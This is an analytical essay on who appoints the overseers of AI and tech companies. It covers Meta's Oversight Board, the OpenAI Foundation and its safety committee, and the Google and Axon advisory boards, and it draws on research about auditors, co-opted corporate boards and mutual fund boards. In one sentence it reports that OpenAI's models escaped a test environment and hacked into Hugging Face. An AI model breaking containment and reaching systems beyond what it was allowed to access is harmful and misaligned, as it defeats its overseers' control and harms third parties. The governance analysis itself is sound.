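The overturn rate would be a poor measure of independence even without summary decisions, because the board chooses its own cases. It can raise the rate by choosing posts that Meta has obviously misjudged, or lower it by choosing posts where the answer is unclear.

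Meta's response to recommendations is also hard to interpret. By late 2025, the board counted about three-quarters of its more than 300 recommendations as implemented or in progress. A cautious board could score higher than a bold one, whose recommendations Meta might ignore more often, by recommending what Meta already planned to do. The total also combines recommendations from before and after 2023.

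Meta's policy changes of January 2025 tested the board's independence more directly. The company ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board at first welcomed the news that Meta would revise its approach to fact-checking. In April, it said Meta had announced the changes hastily and had published no assessment of their effects on human rights. In decisions released at the same time, it told Meta to remove three posts linked to anti-immigrant riots in Britain but allowed two videos about transgender people, which users had reported as hateful, to stay up. The members were willing to criticise a major company decision but could not reverse it.

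The board continued to criticise Meta in 2026. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026) reports that the board saw "serious questions" about due process in how Meta deactivates accounts. In September, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) responded to Meta's plan to test community notes, which are written by users instead of professional fact-checkers, in parts of Latin America. A month later, the Oversight Board (2026) issued a statement from its co-chairs about elections and Meta's handling of the Instagram account of "No Kings", a protest movement against Donald Trump. *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) reports that Meta blamed technical glitches for the removals. Public statements like these can embarrass Meta but are not binding.

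### Why the record cannot settle the question

When Meta stopped helping to choose members, the change affected only new appointments, and most of the board stayed the same. In 2023 the board decided to operate with 26 members instead of the 40 it had once expected. The 17 founding members with second terms, all chosen with Meta's help, would fill about two-thirds of those seats.

Other things changed at about the time Meta stopped choosing the board's members, including the types of decision the board could issue and, later, Meta's own policies. Meta has no similar board whose members it continued to choose, so nobody can tell what would have happened if it had kept choosing this board's members. Experiments that vary who appoints an overseer avoid this problem.

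The board's own files may hold better evidence. The board normally assigns members to standard cases at random, subject to availability and a rule that one panellist must come from the region concerned. Researchers with access to those files could therefore compare how members whom Meta helped to choose and members who joined later voted on similar sets of cases. The board does not publish who sat on each panel, which protects members from retaliation but also prevents outsiders from making this comparison.

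Any effect on the board's independence should grow as the founding members leave. Their second terms ended in spring 2026, and those who stayed for a third must leave by 2029. The last two members chosen with Meta's help joined after the 2023 announcement, so under the nine-year limit they could serve until about 2032.

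## Who chooses the overseers at OpenAI, and what happened to advisory boards that companies appointed alone?

The directors who oversee OpenAI elect one another, and nearly all of them also sit on the board of the company they oversee. They have the legal power to replace the company's directors and stop it from releasing a model. Google and Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, chose every member of their outside advisory boards themselves and gave them no such power. Google closed its advisory council after nine days, and most members of Axon's advisory board resigned in 2022.

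### Two boards with nearly the same members

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for its research. In October 2025 the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the subsidiary became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation like Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace any of them at any time. It does so through special Class N shares. This power is wider than that of Anthropic's trust, which elects only a majority of its company's board.

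Nobody outside the Foundation elects its directors. The bylaws in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's charity regulator, gave the sitting directors the exclusive right to elect directors every year and to remove them at any time, with or without cause. OpenAI must have amended these bylaws since, because they capped the board at seven members and it now has eleven. *Our structure* doesn't mention terms of office. If directors still face yearly elections, they need their colleagues' goodwill to stay, much like Anthropic's trustees.

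Nine of the eleven Foundation directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. The exceptions are the computer scientist Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who was one of Anthropic's first trustees. The Foundation decides whether to keep the company's directors, so most Foundation directors help decide whether they keep their own seats on the company's board.

OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because directors who attend the company's meetings learn what it is doing, and OpenAI's overseers have not always known. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a director until 2023, testified that the company's managers routinely left the board uninformed about major developments.

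But directors can get this information without a vote on the company's board. Kolter attends its meetings as an observer and receives whatever its directors regularly receive. On matters other than safety and security, a director who sits on both boards also has to consider shareholders' returns. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) argues that if these directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire them means almost nothing.

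Shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. This would be difficult at present. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. Without the Foundation's support, a removal would need about nine-tenths of the other votes, so Microsoft alone could block it. Even if shareholders removed a director they considered too cautious, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

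Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its ordinary shares and still appoint the board through its Class N stock. But the Foundation would then lose the votes that now protect its appointees from removal.

### What the attorneys general required

State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to the restructuring, and both set conditions. Among other commitments, Delaware secured the Foundation's sole power to appoint company directors (Delaware News, 2025). The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) details similar conditions, several of which concern who sits on which board.

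| Condition | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Foundation alone appoints company directors while it holds Class N stock | In force |
| The chair of the safety committee is not a company director | Kolter is chair |
| Within a year, at least one more current Foundation director serves only on the Foundation's board | Christiano, a new director, joined only that board in September |
| Most company directors are independent | Altman is the only executive, but others have business ties to OpenAI |
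| Directors on both boards receive yearly training on their duties to each | No public confirmation |
| The Foundation gives 21 days' notice before agreeing to weaken its appointing power | No known attempt to weaken it |

OpenAI had until late October 2026 to meet the condition on a second Foundation-only director. In July, the OpenAI Foundation appointed David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, but also gave them seats on the company's board. Christiano's appointment then raised the number of Foundation-only directors to two, which is presumably what the attorneys general wanted. However, the condition's wording refers to a "current" director, and Christiano was not one when OpenAI signed the memorandum. OpenAI had also described an existing director leaving the company's board. By adding someone new, it met the condition's apparent purpose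 without asking anyone to give up a company seat.

The rule on independent directors is weaker than it looks because the company's own board decides whether a director's outside interests compromise his or her judgment. Not For Private Gain (2026), which checked OpenAI's compliance point by point, found that Vélez and Vince run companies that are large enough customers that OpenAI profiles them on its website. The head of a company that relies on OpenAI's products has some reason to want them released quickly, although he or she is not an OpenAI employee and the company could buy software from someone else.

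Neither attorney general has a say in who becomes a Foundation director. OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked what safeguards would preserve the Foundation's independence (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025). But the attorneys general can sue directors who neglect the charity's mission, and few company-made oversight boards have such an outside enforcer. California's attorney general may already be using these powers, since Bracy reports that the office has confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI.

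### How OpenAI fills its safety committee

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks or halt its release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The Foundation's board chooses the committee from its own members. Altman was on the committee when OpenAI created it in May 2024 and left that September. The chair must now be a director with no seat on the company's board, but the other members may sit on both boards.

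Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its power. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay models and had caused other delays by requesting more data. He said that the company had not pushed back. This could mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked it to give up much. It is unclear which, because the public does not know which models he meant or how long the delays lasted.

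The committee also has to know when to step in. Stokel-Walker notes that under OpenAI's safety framework, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no evidence that they have staff to help them oversee the company. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures to contain the models.

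Christiano joined the committee about seven weeks later. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement described him as "an independent voice" on the industry's safeguards. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. A board that elects its own members can evidently choose a critic. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, so he is not a complete outsider, but few people without such experience could judge the company's technical claims.

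### November 2023 as a test of appointing power

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman. The nonprofit's board then controlled the company directly, with no separate company board in between. The Economist's *Non-profit motives* (2023) explains that the directors represented the interests of "humanity" rather than those of OpenAI's financial backers. Fortune (2023) reported that investors had no vote in choosing the directors.

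Empty seats made the dismissal easier. Three directors had left earlier that year and the board had not replaced them, so it had six members and needed only four votes for a majority. AIPressRoom's *How OpenAI's Bizarre Structure Gave 4 People the Power*, a repost of a Wired article, identifies the four as Toner, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Because the original bylaws allowed removal without cause, the four could also remove Altman from the board and Greg Brockman as its chair. A rule that directors can be removed only for cause would protect a critic from hostile colleagues, but it would also have made it harder to remove Altman, the chief executive, from the board.

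More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 750 employees then threatened to quit, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days.

The negotiations that restored Altman also settled who would sit on the new board. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director. Under the bylaws, only sitting directors could elect new ones, so Altman and his supporters needed their agreement, which gave the outgoing directors bargaining power. Altman did not immediately get his seat back, and he accepted an outside review of what had happened.

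The directors' legal power to make appointments was never in doubt, but they could not make people work for a chief executive whom the staff did not want. If most of the staff had left, the board would have controlled a company that could build little. Investors without a vote could still put pressure on the board because OpenAI needed their money and Microsoft's computers.

A board may still be able to dismiss a popular chief executive. The directors accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" but gave no details, so employees had little reason to take their side. The later review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than a concern about safety, had led to the dismissal. A board that published evidence of a serious danger might keep more of the staff on its side, though nobody has tried this at a leading AI company.

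The new board gradually chose the rest of today's directors. In March 2024 it added Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo, and Altman rejoined. Simo later became OpenAI's chief executive of applications, much as Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar moved from Anthropic's trust to an executive job.

### Could OpenAI's overseers dismiss its chief executive again?

Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports that OpenAI Group can now dismiss its chief executive only if two-thirds of its non-employee directors agree. The account comes from David Schizer, a law professor who testified as an expert for Musk. Appointments announced up to September 2026 imply that the company has eight such directors. If so, six would have to vote for dismissal, and three could block it.

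The Foundation could get around this rule by replacing company directors who refused. If its own board still decides by simple majority, six of its eleven members would be enough. Kolter and Christiano, who have no vote on the company's board, could cast two of those six votes. The seats reserved for Foundation-only directors therefore matter more in a crisis than their number suggests. But replacing the company's directors would take longer than the surprise vote of 2023, so employees and investors would have more time to organise against it.

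Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) judged a repeat extremely unlikely because the nonprofit's board was now "much more tightly under his control". Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* also said the Foundation's directors largely deferred to Altman. These are journalists' assessments, and the delays Kolter described are some evidence against them. The board's composition is easier to check. Of the eight non-employee company directors, only D'Angelo joined before Altman became chief executive in 2019. The other seven are co-opted directors, meaning they joined after the current chief executive took office, and Altman was on the board when it chose most of them.

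### Google's external council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. The company chose all eight members, who were to meet four times that year and advise it on issues such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google did not have to follow their advice or keep the council.

Google appointed Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, to the council. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove her because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Alessandro Acquisti, who studies privacy, withdrew from the council. Google closed it on 4 April, before it had met.

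There was a case for including James, since a council advising a company with billions of users should probably not consist only of people its employees like. But Google had no procedure for hearing objections before it announced the members and no separate body that could defend the choice, so people treated her appointment as a statement of Google's own views. Google could have replaced her or waited for the first meeting, but ending the council was simpler, and nothing in the council's rules prevented it.

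Acquisti's withdrawal had little visible effect compared with the petition. The company's employees had more influence over what happened to its overseers than the overseers did, as was also the case at OpenAI four years later.

### Axon's ethics board

Axon set up its AI ethics board in 2018 and chose the members, who included academics, technologists, civil liberties advocates and people with experience of policing. Accounts of the board's collapse contain little about the length of members' terms. Term length probably made no difference, because Axon had created the board voluntarily and could close it at any time.

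Axon picked the members of its advisory board, but they still opposed some of its plans. In 2019 they advised against putting facial recognition on police body cameras, and the company agreed not to do so for the time being. In 2022 a majority voted against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers.

A few weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, responded by announcing that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. The board publicly objected. Within days Smith said Axon was pausing the project, but nine board members still resigned because they no longer believed the company would take their advice seriously.

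The resignations and the pause came so close together that it is hard to say how much one caused the other, especially since many people outside the board had also condemned the idea of armed drones in schools. The resignations at least made it embarrassing for Axon to restart the project soon. But they also removed most of the project's opponents from the board, and Axon later set up a new advisory council, whose members it again chose itself. Axon's earlier restraint on facial recognition did not last. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that used it.

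### When resignation is the only power

| Body | Who appoints | Term | Who can remove members | Binding power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's board | Its sitting directors | One year under the 2017 bylaws; current term unclear | Its directors, without cause under the 2017 bylaws | Appoints and removes company directors |
| OpenAI's safety committee | The Foundation's board | Not stated | The Foundation's board | Can halt a model's release |
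| Google's council | Google | Until the end of 2019 | Google | None |
| Axon's ethics board | Axon | Unclear | Axon | None |

Members of a purely advisory board can object in private, object in public or resign. Resigning has the most effect when several members leave together and explain why, as at Axon, and when the company's customers care about its reputation. It works only once, because members then lose access to the company's plans and can't warn anyone about later plans.

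OpenAI's employees could threaten to resign to much greater effect than an adviser could, because the company could not operate without its staff. When an adviser leaves, a company loses some good publicity and may face a few awkward questions.

Resigning is usually a worse choice for an overseer with binding power. If Kolter left the safety committee in protest, the Foundation's other directors, nearly all of whom sit on the company's board, would choose his successor. He would give up a vote that might delay a dangerous model in return for a few days of press coverage. Threatening to resign might still be useful if his colleagues kept outvoting him, since he would have less to lose by leaving.

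As of late 2026, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI (which develops the Grok models) have no publicly known outside body that can elect their directors or stop the release of an AI model. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on individual posts but has no authority over which models the company releases. Google reportedly agreed to create an ethics board when it bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014, but it never published the members' names.

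## Do overseers behave differently when the overseen company picks them?

Pollution auditors in India reported far more honestly once the factories they inspected could no longer choose or pay them. In American companies, directors who joined the board under the current chief executive tend to be more lenient with that executive than directors who joined earlier. Both findings suggest that overseers behave differently depending on who picks them, although neither the auditors nor the directors closely resemble the trustees of an AI company.

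Letting a company choose its overseers can weaken oversight. The company can pick people who already sympathise with it, and they may go easy on it because they want to be reappointed. Taking away the company's control over renewal removes that incentive, but the company can still fill the board with sympathisers.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Normally, the factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollutants in the factory's waste water and air emissions. The auditor then sends a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

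Under this system, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But a factory could still shop around for a lenient auditor. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

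In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to change the audit system for a random selection of about half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, each of these factories had to accept an auditor the researchers assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fund paid 52,500 rupees to the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks and 35,000 rupees to the least accurate.

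Late in the second year, the researchers also re-checked some of the factories that still hired their own auditors. Those auditors had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant. The researchers found that 59% did. The table compares the two groups. A reading counts as "just under" the limit if it is between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| Measure | Factory hired the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
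|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just under the limit, by the auditors' figures | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, by the re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings that auditors put within the limit compared with re-checks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though it did not end them.

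Factories in the reformed group also polluted less, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group about six months after the last audits. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped. Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose.

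The regulator's habits probably explain this pattern. It seldom took severe action against factories slightly over the limit, but it threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. Honest reports changed factories' behavior mainly where the regulator was likely to punish them. An honest oversight board that can only advise may have much less effect.

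### How much of the change came from selection?

The experiment simultaneously changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much they paid and whether anyone checked the results. The sample was too small to test each change separately, so Duflo and colleagues could not measure the effect of random assignment alone.

The other changes seem to have mattered. When the accuracy payments began, assigned auditors' reported pollution levels rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the previous trend. Tentative evidence also indicates that auditors who had recently faced a re-check became more accurate, even in factories that still hired them. This suggests that fear of getting caught can improve an overseer's work without a change in who selects them.

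Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on each other. Re-checks alone would have been a weak incentive, because an auditor with a reputation for leniency would still have won more business. If only the fees had risen, auditors could have kept the extra money or returned it to the factories as discounts. Random assignment without a fair fee would have left auditors unable to afford the measurements. A reform that copies only one of these changes may therefore achieve much less than all of them did together.

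The results rule out the possibility that the reform simply attracted more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a factory it had been assigned to than at one that had hired it. This difference came from the firms' incentives. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how the hope of repeat business affects auditors, but it doesn't show much about what happens when a company picks people who already agree with it.

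AI companies often choose their own auditors. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed audit systems in finance, health and other fields and concluded that auditors of AI systems need to be chosen and paid independently of the companies they audit. Companies can also choose some of the committees that review their medical trials, and in legal settlements a company may propose the monitor who will check its conduct.

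### When chief executives help choose directors

Research on company boards offers better evidence on whether people choose sympathetic overseers for themselves. The chief executive often has some say in who is nominated to the board, and shareholders almost always approve the company's nominees, so a chief executive who can influence nominations has nearly as much influence over who is appointed.

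Shivdasani and Yermack (1999), in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, studied 766 appointments of outside directors at large American companies in the mid-1990s. They counted a chief executive as involved in selection if the company had no nominating committee or the chief executive sat on it. Companies with an involved chief executive appointed fewer independent directors and more "gray" ones, meaning outsiders with a conflict of interest, such as a lawyer whose firm works for the company.

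The share price also reacted less favourably to a new independent director when the chief executive had been involved in the selection. Investors apparently expected less from these directors, even though they met the formal test of independence. In an earlier version of the study, Shivdasani and Yermack found that these directors were more likely to sit on many other boards, which would leave them less time for each.

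But a chief executive may have good reasons to want a gray director, since someone who does business with a company may understand it better than a stranger would. Swan and Forsberg (2014) found that Australian companies performed worse after replacing gray directors with independent ones, and that gray directors made better decisions about acquisitions. However, Australia's definition of "gray" includes people linked to large shareholders, whose money at stake gives them a strong reason to watch managers closely. The result is therefore better evidence for having knowledgeable owners on a board than for letting chief executives choose their own supervisors.

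American stock exchanges began to require fully independent nominating committees after 2002. Coles, Daniel and Naveen calculate in *Co-opted Boards* (2014) that the share of companies whose chief executive was involved in selecting directors, by Shivdasani and Yermack's definition, fell from about 54% in 1998 to 1.9% in 2010. Chief executives could still suggest candidates informally or discourage the committee from choosing someone, so researchers needed a measure of influence that did not depend on who sat on the committee.

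### Directors who joined after the chief executive

Coles and colleagues measure co-option as the share of a board's directors who joined after the current chief executive took office.

Suppose a board has ten members, six of whom joined after the chief executive took office. Its co-option is 6 ÷ 10, or 0.6. If seven of the ten are legally independent, the board is 70% independent by the usual measure. But if four of those seven joined after the chief executive took office, only three members are both independent and not co-opted. In the companies that Coles and colleagues studied, average co-option was 0.47. About 69% of directors were independent, but only about 34% were both independent and not co-opted.

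A second version of the measure weights directors by years served, to allow for the greater influence of long-serving directors. If the six newcomers have served three years each and the other four have served twelve years each, the newcomers account for 18 of the board's 66 years of service, so the weighted co-option is 0.27.

The study covered about 1,500 American companies between 1996 and 2010 and compared each company with itself as its board changed. The table shows what happened when co-option rose by one standard deviation (0.32, or about three seats on a board of ten).

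| Outcome | Change with higher co-option |
|---|---|
| Link between poor share returns and the chief executive's dismissal | Weaker by almost two-thirds |
| Chief executive's pay | 7% higher, or about $345,000 a year |
| Link between the chief executive's wealth and the share price | No clear change |
| Capital investment | 3% higher |

The proportion of legally independent directors explained much less. Independent directors who had joined after the chief executive took office also seemed to be weak supervisors. Boards with more independent directors who had joined earlier paid the chief executive less and responded more strongly to poor returns.

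Coles and colleagues counted any chief executive who left before the age of 60 as dismissed, because companies often describe dismissals as voluntary departures. In the main analysis, these early departures were more common at higher levels of co-option, but less closely related to the company's share performance.

A chief executive's success could explain some of these patterns even if directors feel no loyalty. Chief executives who do well tend to stay, and those who stay see more directors join and probably earn more. The results held when Coles and colleagues adjusted for the chief executive's time in office and for new directors' inexperience, but these adjustments don't rule out every unmeasured difference.

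The new stock exchange rules, which from 2002 required most directors of a listed company to be independent, also served as a natural experiment. Companies that fell short added independent directors, all of whom counted as co-opted because the chief executive was already in office. In these companies, higher co-option still went with higher pay and a weaker link between performance and dismissal, though the dismissal result was only marginally significant. The effect on investment was no longer clear. The estimated effect on pay was more than three times as large as in the main analysis, which makes me doubt that the method fully separated co-option from everything else that changed in 2002.

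Even so, the episode shows how a rule can increase both formal independence and co-option. If an AI company answers its critics by adding independent seats and lets its current chief executive help fill them, its board could look stronger but be no tougher on management.

A company might make up for a stricter board in other ways. Kim and Lu found in *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?* (2016) that when regulation forced boards to become more independent, chief executives became more closely connected to the other top executives, partly by appointing them. This did not happen where the chief executive had instead gained social ties with the independent directors. Executives close to the chief executive may be slower to report a problem, which would concern overseers who depend on them for information.

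### What the co-option measure misses at AI companies

Seven of the nine directors on OpenAI's company board are co-opted, which gives it a co-option of at least 0.78, far above the average of 0.47. This partly reflects the settlement after Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023, in which the outgoing board had a say.

The measure works even less well at a company whose founder is still chief executive, because every director who joins after the founder counts as co-opted, no matter who chose them. Anthropic's trustees can elect a director whom Dario Amodei opposes, and the measure will count that director the same as one he picked. The measure is a useful warning sign where management controls nominations, but a poor one where an outside body appoints directors.

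Co-option may also have benefits. *The bright side of co-opted boards* presents evidence that companies with more co-opted directors innovate more, because managers who are less afraid of dismissal can take risks that may not pay off for years. Coles and colleagues found preliminary signs that co-option raises a company's value where research and specialised knowledge matter most. A review, *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*, describes one group of studies that supports this view and another in which co-opted directors fail to protect shareholders. *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (Miah and Hasan, 2025) belongs to the second group. It links co-opted boards to higher executive pay, poorer financial performance and more takeover defences, which protect managers from outside discipline as well.

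These studies are mostly about what is good for shareholders. An AI company's shareholders might gain from a board that lets managers take bold risks, since shareholders profit if the risks succeed. But if a dangerous model caused serious harm, much of that harm would fall on the public. A degree of protection that makes sense for a drug company's research budget could therefore be a bad idea for a body that decides whether a model is safe to release.

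### Friends and admirers

A director can pass every legal test of independence and still be the chief executive's friend, because those tests cover financial and family ties, not social ones. In *It pays to have friends*, Hwang and Kim (2009) found that 87% of the boards in their sample were independent by the usual definition, but only 62% were when social ties also counted.

Boards that passed both tests paid their chief executives significantly less than boards that were independent only in the usual sense. They also tied pay more closely to performance and were more likely to dismiss a chief executive for poor results. Coles and colleagues found the same pattern for directors who joined before the chief executive, although Hwang and Kim measured a different kind of connection.

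The cause is harder to identify. Chief executives with many social connections may be better at their jobs or have more offers from elsewhere, and so command higher pay from any board. They may also share bad news sooner with directors they trust, which would help the board advise them even if that trust made it worse at judging them.

A company can also look for people who have already praised it. In *Hiring Cheerleaders* (2012), Lauren Cohen, Andrea Frazzini and Christopher Malloy studied stock market analysts who later joined the boards of companies they had covered, and found that they had typically been more optimistic about those companies than other analysts were. The analysts published their opinions before they joined, so serving on the board could not have caused them, but an analyst who hoped for a seat might have written favourable reports to get one. Someone who understands a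 company well may also have good reasons to think highly of it, although the study found that the appointed analysts had been relatively poor forecasters.

This kind of selection is easy in AI because many candidates for an oversight board have written or spoken publicly about whether a company should be building advanced AI at all, and how fast. A company can invite the ones who broadly approve of its strategy. Even if every member were honest, well qualified and free of financial conflicts, the board would be unlikely to question whether the strategy was a mistake.

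### How far the findings apply to trustees

None of these studies covered unpaid or lightly paid trustees with a public mission. The Gujarat result probably applies least to them. Auditors there could lose a factory's business to a competitor, and their fees were too low to cover the cost of honest work. A trustee whose main career lies elsewhere has much less to lose by annoying the company.

The comparison with auditors in Gujarat is closer when the company can end a paid trustee's service, as Meta often can. A trustee who displeases Meta could, like those auditors, lose future income. Anthropic has no such direct power over its trustees.

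Checking an overseer's work is also harder in AI. An engineer can go back to a factory and measure the same chimney again, but there is no comparable way to check whether trustees were right to keep a director or whether a committee should have delayed a model, because reasonable people may disagree even after the fact. Re-checks were an important part of the Gujarat reform. Without a good substitute for them, it is more important that the company does not choose the overseer.

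Research on boards is more relevant to trustees, because friendship, gratitude and shared opinions do not depend on pay. A trustee with no financial stake may sincerely believe that the company is safer than its rivals and that slowing it down would only help those rivals. That belief might be correct, but a company that helps choose its trustees can make sure most of them share it.

The effects may be smaller than in ordinary companies, because trustees' reputations often depend on people outside the company and a public mission gives others a standard by which to criticise them. The board members whom Meta and Axon picked still opposed the companies on important questions. Those members had public careers of their own, and their disagreements soon became public. Trustees have less of this protection when they work in private and nobody outside sees their votes.

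Money can also reach trustees indirectly. *Affiliated Corporate Donations and Director Independence* reports that chief executives received more excess pay at companies that gave to charities connected with the directors who set that pay. This does not prove that the donations influenced anyone, because a company with plenty of money may be generous with both pay and donations. But the possibility matters at Anthropic, whose founders plan to give away most of their equity and whose trustees have included the heads of several nonprofit organisations. A rule against owning shares does not cover a large gift from a founder to an organisation that a trustee runs.

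## Can a board that elects its own successors escape the influence of the company that chose its first members?

The company has no formal say over who joins a board that elects its own successors, but the board may keep the outlook of its first members. Members tend to elect people who think as they do, so a majority sympathetic to the company can persist after all the original members have left. American mutual funds have boards of roughly this kind, and their directors almost never dismiss the firm that set up the fund. An outside body that fills or vets seats can prevent this, though it has its own interests.

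When a board elects its own successors, the company chooses members only once. A member who joins later is chosen by colleagues and needs only their support to stay. Founding members may also grow more critical as they learn how the company works, and they eventually leave, as four of Anthropic's first five trustees have. Self-election also prevents a government that wants a more compliant board, or investors who want a less cautious one, from appointing members.

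However, boards usually look for new members among people they already know or admire. This can keep critics out even if nobody intends it, because a candidate who rejects an assumption that every member shares will probably seem like an odd choice. New members may also feel some loyalty to the colleagues who elected them, much as co-opted directors seem to feel towards a chief executive.

### A board with five seats

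Suppose a company picks three board members who share its outlook (sympathisers) and two who do not (sceptics). The remaining members fill each vacancy by majority vote, and the two sceptics happen to leave first. The table compares this board with one where an outside body fills every vacancy and always picks a sceptic.

| Vacancies filled so far | Board elects its own successors | Outside body picks sceptics |
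|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 sympathisers, 2 sceptics | 3 sympathisers, 2 sceptics |
| 1 | 4 sympathisers, 1 sceptic | 3 sympathisers, 2 sceptics |
| 2 | 5 sympathisers | 3 sympathisers, 2 sceptics |
| 3 | 5 sympathisers | 2 sympathisers, 3 sceptics |
| 4 | 5 sympathisers | 1 sympathiser, 4 sceptics |
| 5 | 5 sympathisers | 5 sceptics |

After five vacancies, neither board has any members the company picked. But the self-electing board is more sympathetic to the company than it was at the start, because its sympathetic majority also filled the sceptics' seats. On the other board, where an outside body fills the vacancies, the majority changes at the third vacancy, or at the first if a sympathiser leaves before the sceptics do.

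The order in which members leave matters on the self-electing board too. If a sympathiser leaves first and has no vote on their replacement, the other four members split two against two, and the sceptics can insist on a compromise candidate. Requiring all remaining members to agree on each new colleague would give even a single sceptic this bargaining power, but it would also let any member keep a seat empty.

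Members can misjudge candidates, and people change their minds. Suppose all five members are sympathisers and each successor has a one in five chance of turning out to be a sceptic. The sympathisers lose their majority over the next complete turnover only if at least three of the five successors are sceptics, which has a probability of about 6%. If each successor's chance is one in three, the probability rises to about 21%. The board's original outlook can therefore fade without outside help, but this may take several generations of members if members choose successors carefully.

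Real board members do not divide into two camps as neatly as in the example, and a sympathiser can still vote against the company on a particular decision. A founder who wants a mission to survive hostile investors may also want the majority to be able to choose like-minded successors, because an outside body with bad intentions needs only three vacancies to take over.

### Mutual fund boards and the firms that create them

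A mutual fund pools investors' money, and a separate management firm invests it for a fee. In the United States, the management firm usually creates the fund and assembles its first board. The independent directors must then approve the firm's contract every year. Since the early 2000s, federal rules have in effect required most funds to let their independent directors select and nominate other independent directors.

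An AI company that picked an oversight board and then let it elect its own successors would be doing something similar. Fund directors can also refuse to renew the manager's contract and hire another firm, an unusually strong power that they almost never use. Warren Buffett complained in his 2002 letter to Berkshire Hathaway's shareholders that directors at thousands of funds had routinely rehired the existing manager, however poor its results.

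Fund boards agree to lower fees more readily than they replace managers, but they seldom do so to punish the manager. The finance researchers Jerold Warner and Joanna Shuang Wu found in 2011 that managers' fee rates tended to rise after good performance and to fall as funds grew, since larger funds cost less per dollar to manage. Board membership may still matter, as Peter Tufano and Matthew Sevick found in 1997 that funds with smaller boards and a larger share of independent directors charged lower fees.

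Mutual fund directors nominate one another, but old ties to the fund's management firm persist. Kuhnen (2009), in *Business Networks, Corporate Governance, and Contracting in the Mutual Fund Industry*, found that fund directors and management firms prefer to hire each other, and that the preference is stronger the more they have worked together. So a firm with little formal say over nominations may still end up with directors it knows well.

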